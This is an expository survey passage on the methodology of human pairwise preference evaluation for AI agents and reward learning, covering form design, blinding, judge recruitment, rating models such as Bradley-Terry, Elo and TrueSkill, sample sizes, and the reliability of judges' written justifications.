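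*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test in which ten experts in reinforcement learning taught a simulated robot to move to the right. Each expert spent 21 minutes comparing pairs and 21 minutes using an interface where they could assemble groups from a map of all the recorded behaviour. They gave 86.7% more preferences with the group interface than with pairs, and a smaller share of them contradicted the true reward (10.8% against 12.8%). However, they found the group interface harder to use.

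One choice between two groups can count as many preferences, so the increase in preferences is less impressive than it looks. In a simulation where each method supplied the same number of preferences, groups chosen by software produced worse agents than pairs did. Groups chosen by the simulated judge produced slightly better agents than pairs did, but the difference was not significant.

The paper also reports a 69% increase in reward over pairwise comparison. This figure comes from simulated judges who used the true reward, which a real person doesn't know, to decide which groups to compare. With the real experts, comparing groups led to a better agent in seven of ten sessions. This is encouraging, but ten sessions are too few to be sure.

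Hwang and colleagues used groups to infer what people wanted from a robot that was already trained, and Kompatscher and colleagues used them to train a robot. For a ranking, each group could contain several attempts by the same agent, so one lucky attempt would matter less. But the judge would have more to watch, so this is practical only for short tasks.

### Which answers to accept

Suppose 100 people watch the same two videos. Forty think the left agent did better and twenty prefer the right. Thirty see no difference, and ten think that both agents failed so badly that the comparison is pointless. What happens to the last forty people depends on the form:

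| What the form allows | Answers recorded | Left's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right only | 60 left, 40 right | 60% |
| Left, right or tie, with a tie worth half a win to each | 40 left, 20 right, 40 ties | 60% |
| Left, right or skip | 40 left, 20 right | 67% |
| Left, right, tie or "both bad", with "both bad" ignored | 40 left, 20 right, 30 ties | 61% |

The first row assumes that people without a preference split evenly. The result then matches the second row, but nobody can see that 40 people were guessing. Letting those people skip the question removes them from the data and makes the left agent look stronger. Collecting ties and then deleting them gives the same 67%.

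Real projects differ in much the same way. *RoboArena* evaluators must choose which of two policies they prefer, and also score each one's progress from 0 to 100. They regularly gave both policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Some might have called these pairs equal if ties had been allowed. Hwang and colleagues did not allow ties, but let people skip pairs they could not tell apart. Anupam and colleagues accepted ties but ignored votes that both models were bad, because they wanted to measure partial progress when both agents fail. People in that study disagreed much more about what counted as a tie than about which agent was better.

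A "not applicable" option avoids ambiguous draws like those on BEDD's waterfall form. If neither player builds a house, judges can choose it when asked which house looks better, and the pair is left out of the results for that question.

Asking how strongly people prefer an agent can reverse the result. Suppose forty judges call the left agent slightly better, worth one point each, and twenty call the right agent much better, worth three points each. The right agent leads by 60 points to 40, although twice as many judges preferred the left. Scoring strength improves on counting votes only if "much better" means about the same to every judge. People use scales differently, which is a main reason for choosing comparisons over ratings.

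Filtering answers by confidence raises a similar problem. If 40 judges prefer the left agent and 20 prefer the right, but 25 of the first group and five of the second are unsure, removing the unsure answers leaves 15 votes each. People also may not know when they are unreliable. FARPLS users were more consistent than the other group, but not significantly more confident. Lyu and colleagues asked about confidence only once, at the end, so ratings for individual answers might work better.

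For most rankings, the safest form offers left, right, tie, "both unacceptable" and a way to abstain, as in *CoArena*. An analyst can merge these answers later but cannot separate answers that the form combined.

### Hiding names and changing sides

A judge who knows which company made an agent may favour it, so most arenas hide the names until after the vote. In *DSArena*, users know that one of the two analyses comes from the model they selected, but not which one. Blinding matters even more for robots, because the evaluator sets up the scene by hand. An evaluator who knew which policy came next might unintentionally place a cup where that policy could reach it more easily. *RoboArena* evaluators receive only the network addresses of the two policies.

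The software should also decide at random which agent appears on the left. Suppose two agents are equally good, and judges split evenly on 80 pairs out of 100 but have no preference on the other 20 and click "left" anyway. If the first agent is always on the left, it wins 60 to 40. If the agents change sides at random, those 20 votes split about evenly and the false lead disappears on average. *DSArena* and *LH-Bench* randomise the sides.

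Researchers can show an automated judge every pair in both orders, as Chi and colleagues did. This is less useful with people, who may remember their first answer.

### Crowd workers, experts and users

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but their care and knowledge vary. Milani and colleagues accepted only Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 10,000 jobs and had an acceptance rate of at least 99%. These workers then took an eight-question Minecraft test that asked, for example, which creatures can hurt a player. To pass, they had to get at least 65% of the boxes right, whether by ticking them or leaving them blank. This was a low bar because most of the options were right answers, so a person who ticked nearly everything would have come close to passing.

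The BEDD researchers later removed workers whose answers fell below their standards, for example because they gave the same answer to every task. The public data still contains these answers and a list of the removed workers, so anyone who reuses BEDD has to filter them out. The researchers' check might miss a worker who clicked at random. Repeating a few pairs, as FARPLS does, would be a better way to find such workers.

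Experts can notice problems that others miss, but they are few and may have interests of their own. *RoboArena* plans to give evaluators one credit for each comparison they run, which they can use to have others test their own policy. This is a clever way to recruit skilled judges, but many of them will be competitors. Hiding the policies' names helps, although a researcher might recognise how their own robot moves. The project has not tested what happens if evaluators cheat.

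Wang and colleagues used paid specialist annotators who had a degree and at least six months' experience of similar work, passed tests in English and Linux, and completed two sample tasks. An experienced reviewer then labelled every trajectory independently before commenting on the annotator's labels. This approach suits a small set of difficult trajectories better than an arena that needs thousands of votes.

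Users who set the task have a different advantage because they know what they wanted, while an outsider has to work it out from the request. Anupam and colleagues asked new judges to compare the agents on 25 tasks that other people had set. The majority of the new judges matched the original user's vote on 63.2% of the tasks, and on all of them when ties were left out. Outsiders therefore seem able to replace the user on simple web tasks when one agent is clearly better, but this is less likely to hold when success depends on the user's taste or private knowledge.

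However, users are not always good judges of quality. Someone who asks an agent to analyse data because they lack the skill may not spot a statistical mistake. Users also come and go as they please, so researchers usually have to filter votes afterwards instead of screening users beforehand.

### Arena Webdev Preferences

The filtering is especially visible in Arena Webdev Preferences, which Chi and colleagues released in October 2026. Its votes come from Code Arena, where a user asks for a website, two hidden agents each build one, and the user chooses the better result. The dataset covers 6,858 votes from July 2026, each with the request, both finished websites and both agents' trajectories. The researchers believe it is the largest open collection of its kind, although they released only 6,390 votes publicly.

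| Type of website | Votes |
|---|---|
| Games | 1,288 |
| Brand sites | 1,246 |
| Content-creation tools | 1,020 |
| Data applications | 949 |
| Simulations | 904 |
| Designs based on a reference | 753 |
| Consumer applications | 698 |

Half of the votes came more than 188 seconds after the agents finished, which suggests that many users tried out the sites, but the researchers had already removed votes that came after less than one minute or more than ten. They also removed ties, pairs whose code differed by 5% or less, and pairs in which either website failed to build. The data contains no votes from the European Union, the United Kingdom or four other European countries.

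These rules remove many careless votes, and they suit the researchers' purpose of testing how well automated judges predict people's choices. They make the data less suitable for ranking agents, because an agent's failures to produce a working website are left out and don't count against it. The time limit can also remove good judgements. If one site builds correctly but opens as a blank page, a user needs only a few seconds to choose the other.

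## How do choices become ratings, and how many are needed?

Once the filtering is over, an analyst has a list of wins, losses and ties to turn into ratings. Suppose judges have compared agents A and B 100 times, and A has won 70. The Bradley-Terry model gives each agent a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

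The difference between two agents' strengths is the natural logarithm of the odds that one is chosen over the other. If A's odds against B are 70 to 30, or 2.33, the difference is ln 2.33, or about 0.85. Adding 10 to both strengths would not change the difference, so analysts fix one agent's strength at an arbitrary value and measure the others relative to it.

Many league tables use Elo points instead, a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, which here is 147. To convert a gap back into a win rate:

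P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

For example, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, rated three agents that try to repair damage on a computer. The best agent led the second by 45 points and the third by 120, which means it would win about 56% of comparisons with the second and only about 67% with the third.

With more than two agents, software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. These strengths also predict results between agents that were never compared directly. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, so A should beat C 78% of the time.

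Elo's own method updates the ratings after every game. The change is K × (result − expected result), where K sets the step size and a win counts as 1. If K is 24 and A leads by 147 points, A gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 16.8 for a defeat. Seventy wins and thirty defeats then cancel out, so the lead stays near 147. But the final ratings depend partly on the order of the votes, which makes little sense when the agents never change. *CoArena* shows judges this running rating, but publishes one that it regularly refits to all the votes at once.

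### The same formula for training

Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to segments instead of agents. The strength of a segment is R, the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts for its steps:

P(segment 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training reduces the following loss, added up over all the pairs that judges compared:

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(segment 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(segment 2 preferred)]

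If the judge chose segment 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the judge called the segments equal, both are 0.5. The researchers left out pairs that the judge declined to compare.

Suppose the model predicts rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three steps of one segment, and 0.1, 0 and 0.05 for the other. The totals are 1.00 and 0.15, a gap of 0.85, so the model gives the first segment a 70% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.36 if the judge chose it and 1.20 if not, so surprising answers change the model more.

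One comparison doesn't show which step impressed the judge, so the model needs many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. The sum also gives early and late steps equal weight. This hardly matters in a two-second clip, but a judge watching someone build a house for twelve minutes may care mostly about how the house looks at the end.

The plain formula also assigns almost zero probability to a mistake on an obvious pair, so one careless click can produce a huge loss. To allow for random answers, Christiano and colleagues replace P with 0.05 + 0.9P. The probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, and its loss never exceeds 3.0.

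### TrueSkill

BEDD's ratings come from TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, developed for Microsoft's Xbox Live gaming service. It belongs to the same family as Thurstone's law, since it assumes that performance varies along a normal curve. It works as follows:

1. Each player has a mean, μ, which is the best estimate of their skill, and a standard deviation, σ, which is the uncertainty of that estimate. On Xbox Live, a new player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.33.
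2. In each game, a player's performance varies around their skill, with a standard deviation of 4.17. The better performance wins, unless the two are within a set margin, which makes a draw.
3. After the game, the system works out which skills would best explain the result, given what it already knew. The winner's μ goes up and the loser's goes down, and a surprising result moves them further. A draw brings the two means closer together.
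4. Each player's σ usually shrinks, because the result has supplied information.

If two newcomers meet and draws are impossible, the winner moves to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and σ falls to 7.2 for both. If a newcomer instead beats an established player whose μ is also 25 but whose σ is only 1, the newcomer rises to 30.4 and the established player drops by less than 0.1. Elo with a fixed K would move both by the same amount.

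Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo because it estimates uncertainty and can handle comparisons of more than two agents at once. Their software used the uncertainty estimates to pick the next pair, but BEDD's judges only ever compared two agents, so the study didn't need the other feature. These are reasons to prefer TrueSkill to basic Elo but not to Bradley-Terry, because the uncertainty of Bradley-Terry ratings can also be estimated. Li and colleagues did this by refitting their ratings to 1,000 random resamples of the data.

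### Reading BEDD's ratings

BEDD has a separate TrueSkill rating for each task. To combine them, Milani and colleagues took the mean of each player's rating on a task, subtracted the average across all players, and divided by the standard deviation across players. They never divided by less than 1, so that noise wouldn't look like a real difference on a task where everyone performed alike. They then gave the four tasks equal weight.

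| Player | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
| First human | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| voggite (third-placed team) | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
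| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 |

On a single task, a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average player. GoUp's 0.73 is therefore not a completion rate. We can't convert its lead of 0.60 over UniTeam into a win rate, because the normalisation removed the original TrueSkill scale. The scores also depend on who took part. If ten more random agents had entered, everyone else's scores would have shifted even if they had played the same way.

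GoUp's first place among the programs looks secure, since it leads by a wide margin on two tasks and is ahead of UniTeam on three. Second place is much less secure, because UniTeam holds it only on the strength of the cave task, and voggite would have come second if the waterfall task had counted double. The organisers had no particular reason beyond simplicity to weight the tasks equally. Eight other teams scored between −0.15 and −0.38, so their exact order probably means little.

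### How many comparisons

The 95% interval around a win rate p, after n independent comparisons, is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

In the opening example, 70 wins out of 100 give an interval of 61% to 79%. The gap of 147 Elo points could therefore be anything from about 78 to 230. For two evenly matched agents, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Interval around a 50% win rate | Comparisons needed | In Elo points |
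|---|---|---|
| ± 10 percentage points | 97 | ± 70 |
| ± 5 | 385 | ± 35 |
| ± 2.5 | 1,537 | ± 17 |
| ± 1 | 9,604 | ± 7 |

Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons. If one agent really wins 55% of the time, a study with 385 comparisons has only about an even chance of showing that it is better. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780.

These figures apply to one pair of agents. BEDD has 17 players, which form 136 pairs, and 722 comparisons on the cave task, or about five per pair. The ratings are usable only because TrueSkill combines evidence across opponents, and each player took part in about 85 cave comparisons.

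That is well above Microsoft's rule of thumb for two-player games, which is at least 12 games per player and up to three times as many in practice. But Microsoft mainly wants to match players with suitable opponents, and separating close rivals takes more data. For the 2021 BASALT competition, Shah and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking became reasonably stable, and each entry's rating still had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If they used the Xbox Live scale, two entries would have to differ by about 2 points (a 63% win rate) before we could be confident that one was better.

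### Comparisons that are not independent

The table assumes that every comparison supplies new information. In practice, the same judges, tasks and trajectories appear repeatedly. Suppose 11 judges make 35 comparisons each, for a total of 385, and any two answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1. The formula for correlated answers on a BEDD form applies here too, so the effective number of comparisons is

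385 / (1 + (35 − 1) × 0.1) = 87.5

The interval is then about ± 10 points instead of ± 5. Tasks have a similar effect. If all 385 comparisons take place in one Minecraft world with a cave beside the starting point, we learn very little about how well the agents search. *CoArena* counts several judges' votes on one pair of trajectories as a single result, because extra judges add no new attempts by the agents.

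An analyst can allow for repeated judges by resampling whole judges instead of single answers:

1. Draw judges at random from the list, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all of a judge's answers each time that judge is drawn.
3. Fit the ratings again.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of an agent's ratings is its interval.

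Resampling judges instead of single votes can change the conclusion. Suppose agent A beats B by 60 votes to 40, but one of the eight judges cast 30 of the 100 votes, all for A. The other seven cast 10 each and together preferred B by 40 to 30. Resampling single votes leaves A ahead about 98% of the time. Resampling judges leaves out the judge with 30 votes about a third of the time, and B is then usually ahead.

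The analyst can draw tasks in the same way, keeping all of each task's answers and trajectories together. To allow for both judges and tasks, the analyst draws them separately and multiplies the counts, so an answer counts six times if its judge was drawn twice and its task three times. With only ten or eleven worlds per task, as in BEDD, the intervals are rough. Adding new worlds would help much more than collecting more votes on the same ones.

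### What a single scale assumes

Giving each agent one number assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry also assumes that the sizes of the gaps add up, so in the earlier example A should beat C 78% of the time. If A wins only 55% of the time, people still prefer A to C, but no three strengths fit all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test. A single scale fits perfectly only if the logarithms of the odds add up to zero around every loop of agents, such as A to B to C and back to A. In this example, they add up to 0.85 + 0.41 − 0.20 = 1.06.

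Software still produces a ranking when the test fails, and the paper shows that this ranking can be the reverse of the one people would give after full consideration. Passing the test doesn't prove that the ranking is right either, because a single scale can perfectly represent a consistent bias, such as judges favouring a familiar format.

Preferences can also form a complete circle. Suppose a third of the judges care most about safety, a third about speed and a third about tidiness:

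| Judges care most about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Tidiness | C | A | B |

A group's preferences can be circular even when each judge is consistent. For example, two thirds of the judges may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Bradley-Terry would give all three agents the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in each pairing, although the preferred agent actually wins 67% of the time. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) connects this problem, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox, to paired comparisons. The paper uses the number of such three-way cycles to measure how far a set of results is from a single ranking.

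*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single judge's choices can also form a circle if different qualities decide different pairs. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) argues that circles arise naturally in contests that involve several skills or strategies. Many agent tasks fit that description.

No study seems to have measured how often people's choices between agent trajectories form circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Counting circles isn't enough, because chance also produces them. If three agents are equally good and a majority vote decides each pair, two of the eight equally likely sets of results are circles. The order in which options are shown can add more, so *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) varied it when looking for circles in automated judges' choices between text answers.

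Statisticians have extended Bradley-Terry to allow for circular preferences, for example in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026). These models have more quantities to estimate, so five comparisons per pair are unlikely to be enough. A simpler precaution is to publish each pair's win rate alongside the ratings, so readers can see where the two don't match.

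### Ties

How ties are counted can change a rating considerably. In the earlier example of 100 people watching the same two videos, counting each tie as half a win for each agent gave the left agent 60% of the wins, a lead of 70 Elo points. Dropping the ties raised its share to 67% and its lead to 120 points.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts every decisive vote twice so that all votes have equal weight. Other methods give ties their own probability, as TrueSkill does with its draw margin. *CoArena* describes two extensions of Bradley-Terry that also do this. Rao and Kupper's is similar to TrueSkill's method, while Davidson's adds a separate tendency to tie.

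*Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects to dropping draws because many draws between two players suggest they are about equally strong. This is plausible for games, but Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found little sign of it in three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. They were 37% more likely on very easy requests and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, as rated by GPT-4.1. Leaving draws out of the rating updates improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system, while leaving out the same number of random votes did not.

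The improvement is small. For Elo on Search Arena, where the competitors are agents that look up information, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Draws between Minecraft agents often happen for the opposite reason, because the task was too hard to separate them. Judges called 44% of the animal pen comparisons a draw, and most of the programs there probably failed to build a working pen. Such draws don't show that the agents are equally skilled. Since it isn't clear which treatment of draws is best for agents, an analyst should calculate the ratings both with and without them and report any change in the ranking.

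### Rankings that depend on a few votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes need to be removed to change the leader of a ranking. The method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two competitors, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm the change. Most of the data concerns text answers, though one dataset, Webdev Arena, compares websites that models built.

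| Data | Removals that changed the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one of the two best models lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Bradley-Terry gives such a defeat a very low probability, so it lowers the losing model's rating more than a defeat by a close rival would.

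This mainly shows that the top two models were too close to separate. The method searches for the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the result. When two competitors are nearly level, removing a few well-chosen votes can always swap them. The basketball results are also more fragile than those of most of the arenas, yet people still consider basketball scores informative.

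Intervals should make this obvious, but they don't entirely solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found cases where one model led alone in a ranking based on intervals, but lost its sole lead when a small share of the votes was removed. They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make the ranking more robust.

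Random voting is a more realistic threat to a ranking than the deletion of perfectly chosen votes. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved models by up to five places.

Nobody seems to have run the deletion test on BEDD, although its data is public. GoUp would probably keep its lead, but UniTeam might lose its lead over voggite. *CoArena* gives each agent a range of plausible ranks instead of a single place. This would have suited the 2022 competition, where UniTeam and voggite were 0.07 apart and the prizes for second and third place were $4,000 and $3,000.

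## What do written justifications tell an evaluator, and can they be believed?

An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone why UniTeam finished 0.07 ahead of voggite. A judge who voted for the left agent may have liked how it searched for the cave, or may have thought the other one looked like a bot. The judge may not even have watched the videos. Many evaluators therefore also ask for a written justification, in which judges explain their choice in free text.

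Reasons contain information that choices don't, at least for text answers. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on 1,242 pairs of chatbot answers. Fifteen people had compared the answers on five criteria and explained each choice, and the contestants' programs had to predict both. The best program predicted 57% of the choices, where guessing would give 25%, but GPT-4o judged that only 33% of its explanations matched the human ones. So at least two in five of its correct predictions must have come with a different reason from the human one. The program used a very small language model, and a current one would probably do better.

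### What BEDD's judges wrote

BEDD's judges wrote 114,070 words of justification, about 37 per comparison. The average justification was about twice the required 100 characters.

Even a short reason can show how a judge chose between two players. One judge of the cave task wrote that the left player "went AFK" (away from keyboard), presumably meaning that it had stood still. The same judge wrote that the other player "seemed to go to more new places than before". "Before" may refer to a video from an earlier job. If so, the judge was comparing the player not only with its opponent but also with remembered attempts, which the form did not ask for. A judge of the house task preferred the player that managed to build a house, but added that it had used the wrong type of block, so finishing the house mattered more to this judge than matching the village.

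Nobody seems to have sorted all 3,049 reasons by content. Milani and colleagues measured their length and used TextBlob, a program that by default looks up words in a dictionary of positive and negative terms, to classify their wording as positive, neutral or negative. It rated almost 80% of the reasons as positive for the cave task, 76% for waterfalls, 63% for houses and 57% for animal pens. The researchers suggest that judges focus more on successes when a task is easy. This is plausible, but the answers to the direct questions already show which tasks the players failed.

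The results by player show the limits of the method more clearly. They cover the 394 comparisons among six players, and the last column repeats each player's average rating:

| Player in the comparison | Positive reasons | Negative reasons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 92% | 5% | 2.43 |
| First human | 92% | 6% | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 74% | 19% | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 66% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Cloning baseline | 65% | 26% | −0.32 |
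| Random agent | 63% | 28% | −1.35 |

The program labelled the reasons positive in 63% of the random agent's comparisons, but clearly not because judges admired the agent. Each reason discusses two players, and the program gives the whole text one label. If a judge praises a human expert for beating the random agent, the reason counts as positive for both players. The word "better" also sounds positive whichever player it describes.

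The sentiment of the written justifications distinguishes comparisons that include a human from those that don't, but little else. The random agent and the cloning baseline had statistically indistinguishable sentiment, although the judges' votes put them a full point apart. Sentiment scoring therefore lost information that the votes contained and gave none about the judges' criteria.

### Sorting reasons by hand

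Having people read and classify the reasons is more informative. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) did this for agents that cross a three-dimensional game map to reach a target. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, each with one video of a person playing and one of an agent, and said which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world" and why. With two older agents, the typical judge identified the person five times out of six. The researchers then trained a new agent to avoid sudden camera swings, collisions with walls and slow movement. With this agent, the typical judge did no better than chance.

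Two of the researchers sorted 395 of the reasons using six codes:

- smoothness of movement
- how purposeful the player seemed
- avoiding collisions
- responding to the surroundings, such as staying on a path
- intuition, as in "just a feeling"
- similarity to how the judge plays

The researchers also noted which player each remark described and whether that player showed more or less of the quality. If a judge wrote that one player ran in straight lines while the other ran in circles and hit things, they coded the praise and the criticism separately. When both researchers coded the same 99 reasons, their average kappa was 0.78, so the method is fairly repeatable. However, they had first removed reasons that were ambiguous or didn't fit any code.

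Judges mentioned smoothness most, accounting for about 40% of the codes for the player they thought was human and 49% for the other. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned it equally often, but accurate judges more often described the human as smooth, while inaccurate ones more often took smooth movement as a sign of a machine. Counting topics alone would have missed this difference, which also shows that a sensible-sounding reason does not guarantee a good judgement.

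The reasons also showed that judges understood the question in different ways. One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping from such a height. Another thought that bumping briefly into a wall was human, because players get distracted. The first was imagining a person in the real world, as the form asked, while the second was imagining someone playing a game. Of the 53 reasons Milani and colleagues checked, 11 clearly referred to playing a game, two clearly referred to real life, and 40 were unclear. The researchers suspect that earlier questions about gaming experience had made the judges think of games. Collecting more votes without reasons would not have revealed this misunderstanding. Milani and colleagues acknowledge in the BEDD paper that its question about which player seemed more human-like can be read in the same two ways.

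Sorting by hand takes time, so *RoboArena* tried using language models. One model labels the type of task, the lighting and the clutter from the opening images of each robot trial. Another uses the evaluators' choices and explanations to write a report on one robot policy's strengths and weaknesses. The report must cite particular trials for each claim, and software adds the videos of those trials so that a researcher can check the claim.

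The citations protect well against invented claims but less well against selective ones. A report that a robot drops cups could cite three real videos of dropped cups and leave out thirty in which the robot held on. Giving the number of trials for and against each claim would make such omissions easier to spot.

### From 40 reasons to eight questions

Li and colleagues provide the best example of putting reasons to use, because they turned a few of them into questions for later judges. They studied what people value when an agent has to repair damage it has done on a computer. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in the style of a few examples, along with plans for repairing the damage. In one of those examples, an agent has retrained a program that screens job applications, and strong candidates now get low scores. At this stage judges compared plans rather than trajectories, so their answers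 concern what an agent should intend to do.

Twenty judges with programming skills each compared two pairs of plans, making 40 comparisons in total. They imagined that the harm had happened to them, wrote what they liked and disliked about each plan, chose one and explained the choice. One judge preferred a plan because it would stop further damage immediately, while the alternative was "mostly paperwork". Another pointed out that millions of dollars were at stake and wanted a plan that began to compensate the victims.

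The researchers then used thematic analysis, a standard method for finding patterns in text. The analyst reads all the answers, labels the relevant passages, groups the labels into themes and checks the themes against the answers. The researchers turned the themes into eight dimensions that a judge could rate from 1 to 5.

In the next stage, 230 judges rated both plans on every dimension, then made a choice and explained it. Li and colleagues collected 1,130 such comparisons and used logistic regression to estimate how much each dimension counted. For two plans A and B, the model can be written as

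ln(odds of choosing A) = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + β₈d₈

where each d is A's rating minus B's on one dimension, and β is the weight of that dimension. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each plan's strength calculated from its ratings. The p-value in the table is the probability of a weight at least this far from zero if the dimension made no difference.

| Dimension | What the judge rated | Weight | p-value |
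|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent could carry out the plan | 0.258 | 0.001 |
| Focus | Whether it targets the core problem without needless changes or complexity | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| Side harms | Whether it avoids causing new harm | 0.089 | 0.357 |
| Communication | How well it informs the people affected | 0.086 | 0.230 |
| Autonomy | Whether it respects users' choices | 0.054 | 0.490 |
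| Likelihood of success | Whether it will probably work | −0.023 | 0.804 |
| Long-term resolution | Whether it prevents a recurrence | −0.082 | 0.237 |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether it deals with every part of the harm | −0.319 | 0.002 |

Suppose plan A scores one point higher than plan B on each of speed and focus, one point lower on comprehensiveness, and the same on everything else. The log-odds of A being chosen are 0.258 + 0.249 + 0.319 = 0.826, so the model gives A a 70% chance. If the plans differed only in A being one point faster, its chance would be 56%. Li and colleagues conclude that people favour fast, targeted repairs, even when they are less thorough.

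The preference for speed and focus is believable, but the negative weight for comprehensiveness needs careful interpretation. It describes a comparison between two plans with equal ratings on the other seven dimensions. Such pairs may be rare, since a plan that deals with every harm will often also seem better at preventing a recurrence. The researchers suggest that thorough plans may have seemed complex or slow. But the model already includes ratings of speed and needless complexity, so this explains the negative weight only if those ratings didn't fully capture what bothered the judges.

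The near-zero weight for likelihood of success is also odd, since people surely care whether a repair works. Perhaps the plans seldom differed much in this respect, or judges' ratings of success overlapped with their other ratings. So a weight near zero doesn't show that a quality is unimportant to people.

Priorities also varied with the scenario. Li and colleagues used software to sort the scenarios into ten topics and compared the weights across them. Respect for users' choices counted most in scenarios about mental health support, and speed counted most in those about routing city traffic. Communication counted most when an agent managed access to accounts and least on social media. A single set of weights therefore leaves out real differences between situations. It also leaves out differences between people, since two judges of the same plans agreed only slightly more often than chance.

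The study makes a good case for collecting a small number of detailed reasons before writing a form. Forty reasons were enough to produce eight usable questions. However, twenty American graduates with programming skills may have missed things that other people care about. The later judges also wrote reasons, but the researchers used these mainly to check that the judges were paying attention.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

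Some of the first twenty judges criticised plans for leaving existing damage unrepaired, which amounts to saying the plans were not comprehensive enough. In the regression, however, comprehensiveness counted against a plan. Different people judged different plans in the two stages, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone misreported their reasons, but psychologists have long suspected that people often don't know why they chose something.

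*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) traces the evidence back to 1977 work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

The same could happen with two equally good agents. Randomising which side each agent appears on removes the effect of a preference for one side from the ratings, but not from the justifications, because judges with that preference still write something about the agents.

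In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials. In the others, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

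Wu's repeat of the experiment with chatbot answers is the closest existing test to judging agents. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected, and they had to explain why it was better. Four times per worker, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Workers objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

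The headline figure of 91% undetected makes the reasons look worse than they were. Language models sorted the 200 reasons according to which answer they described, and Wu reports that all the initial labels were checked by hand:

| What the worker wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fits the answer they really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
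| Gave a reason that fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a vague reason that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Workers clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only about a fifth of the reasons. One worker praised an answer as specific and accurate for calling Venus the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun, but had originally chosen an answer that explained how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. More than a third of the reasons still described the original choice, even though the worker was looking at the other answer. These workers apparently remembered what they had liked, whether or not they noticed the swap.

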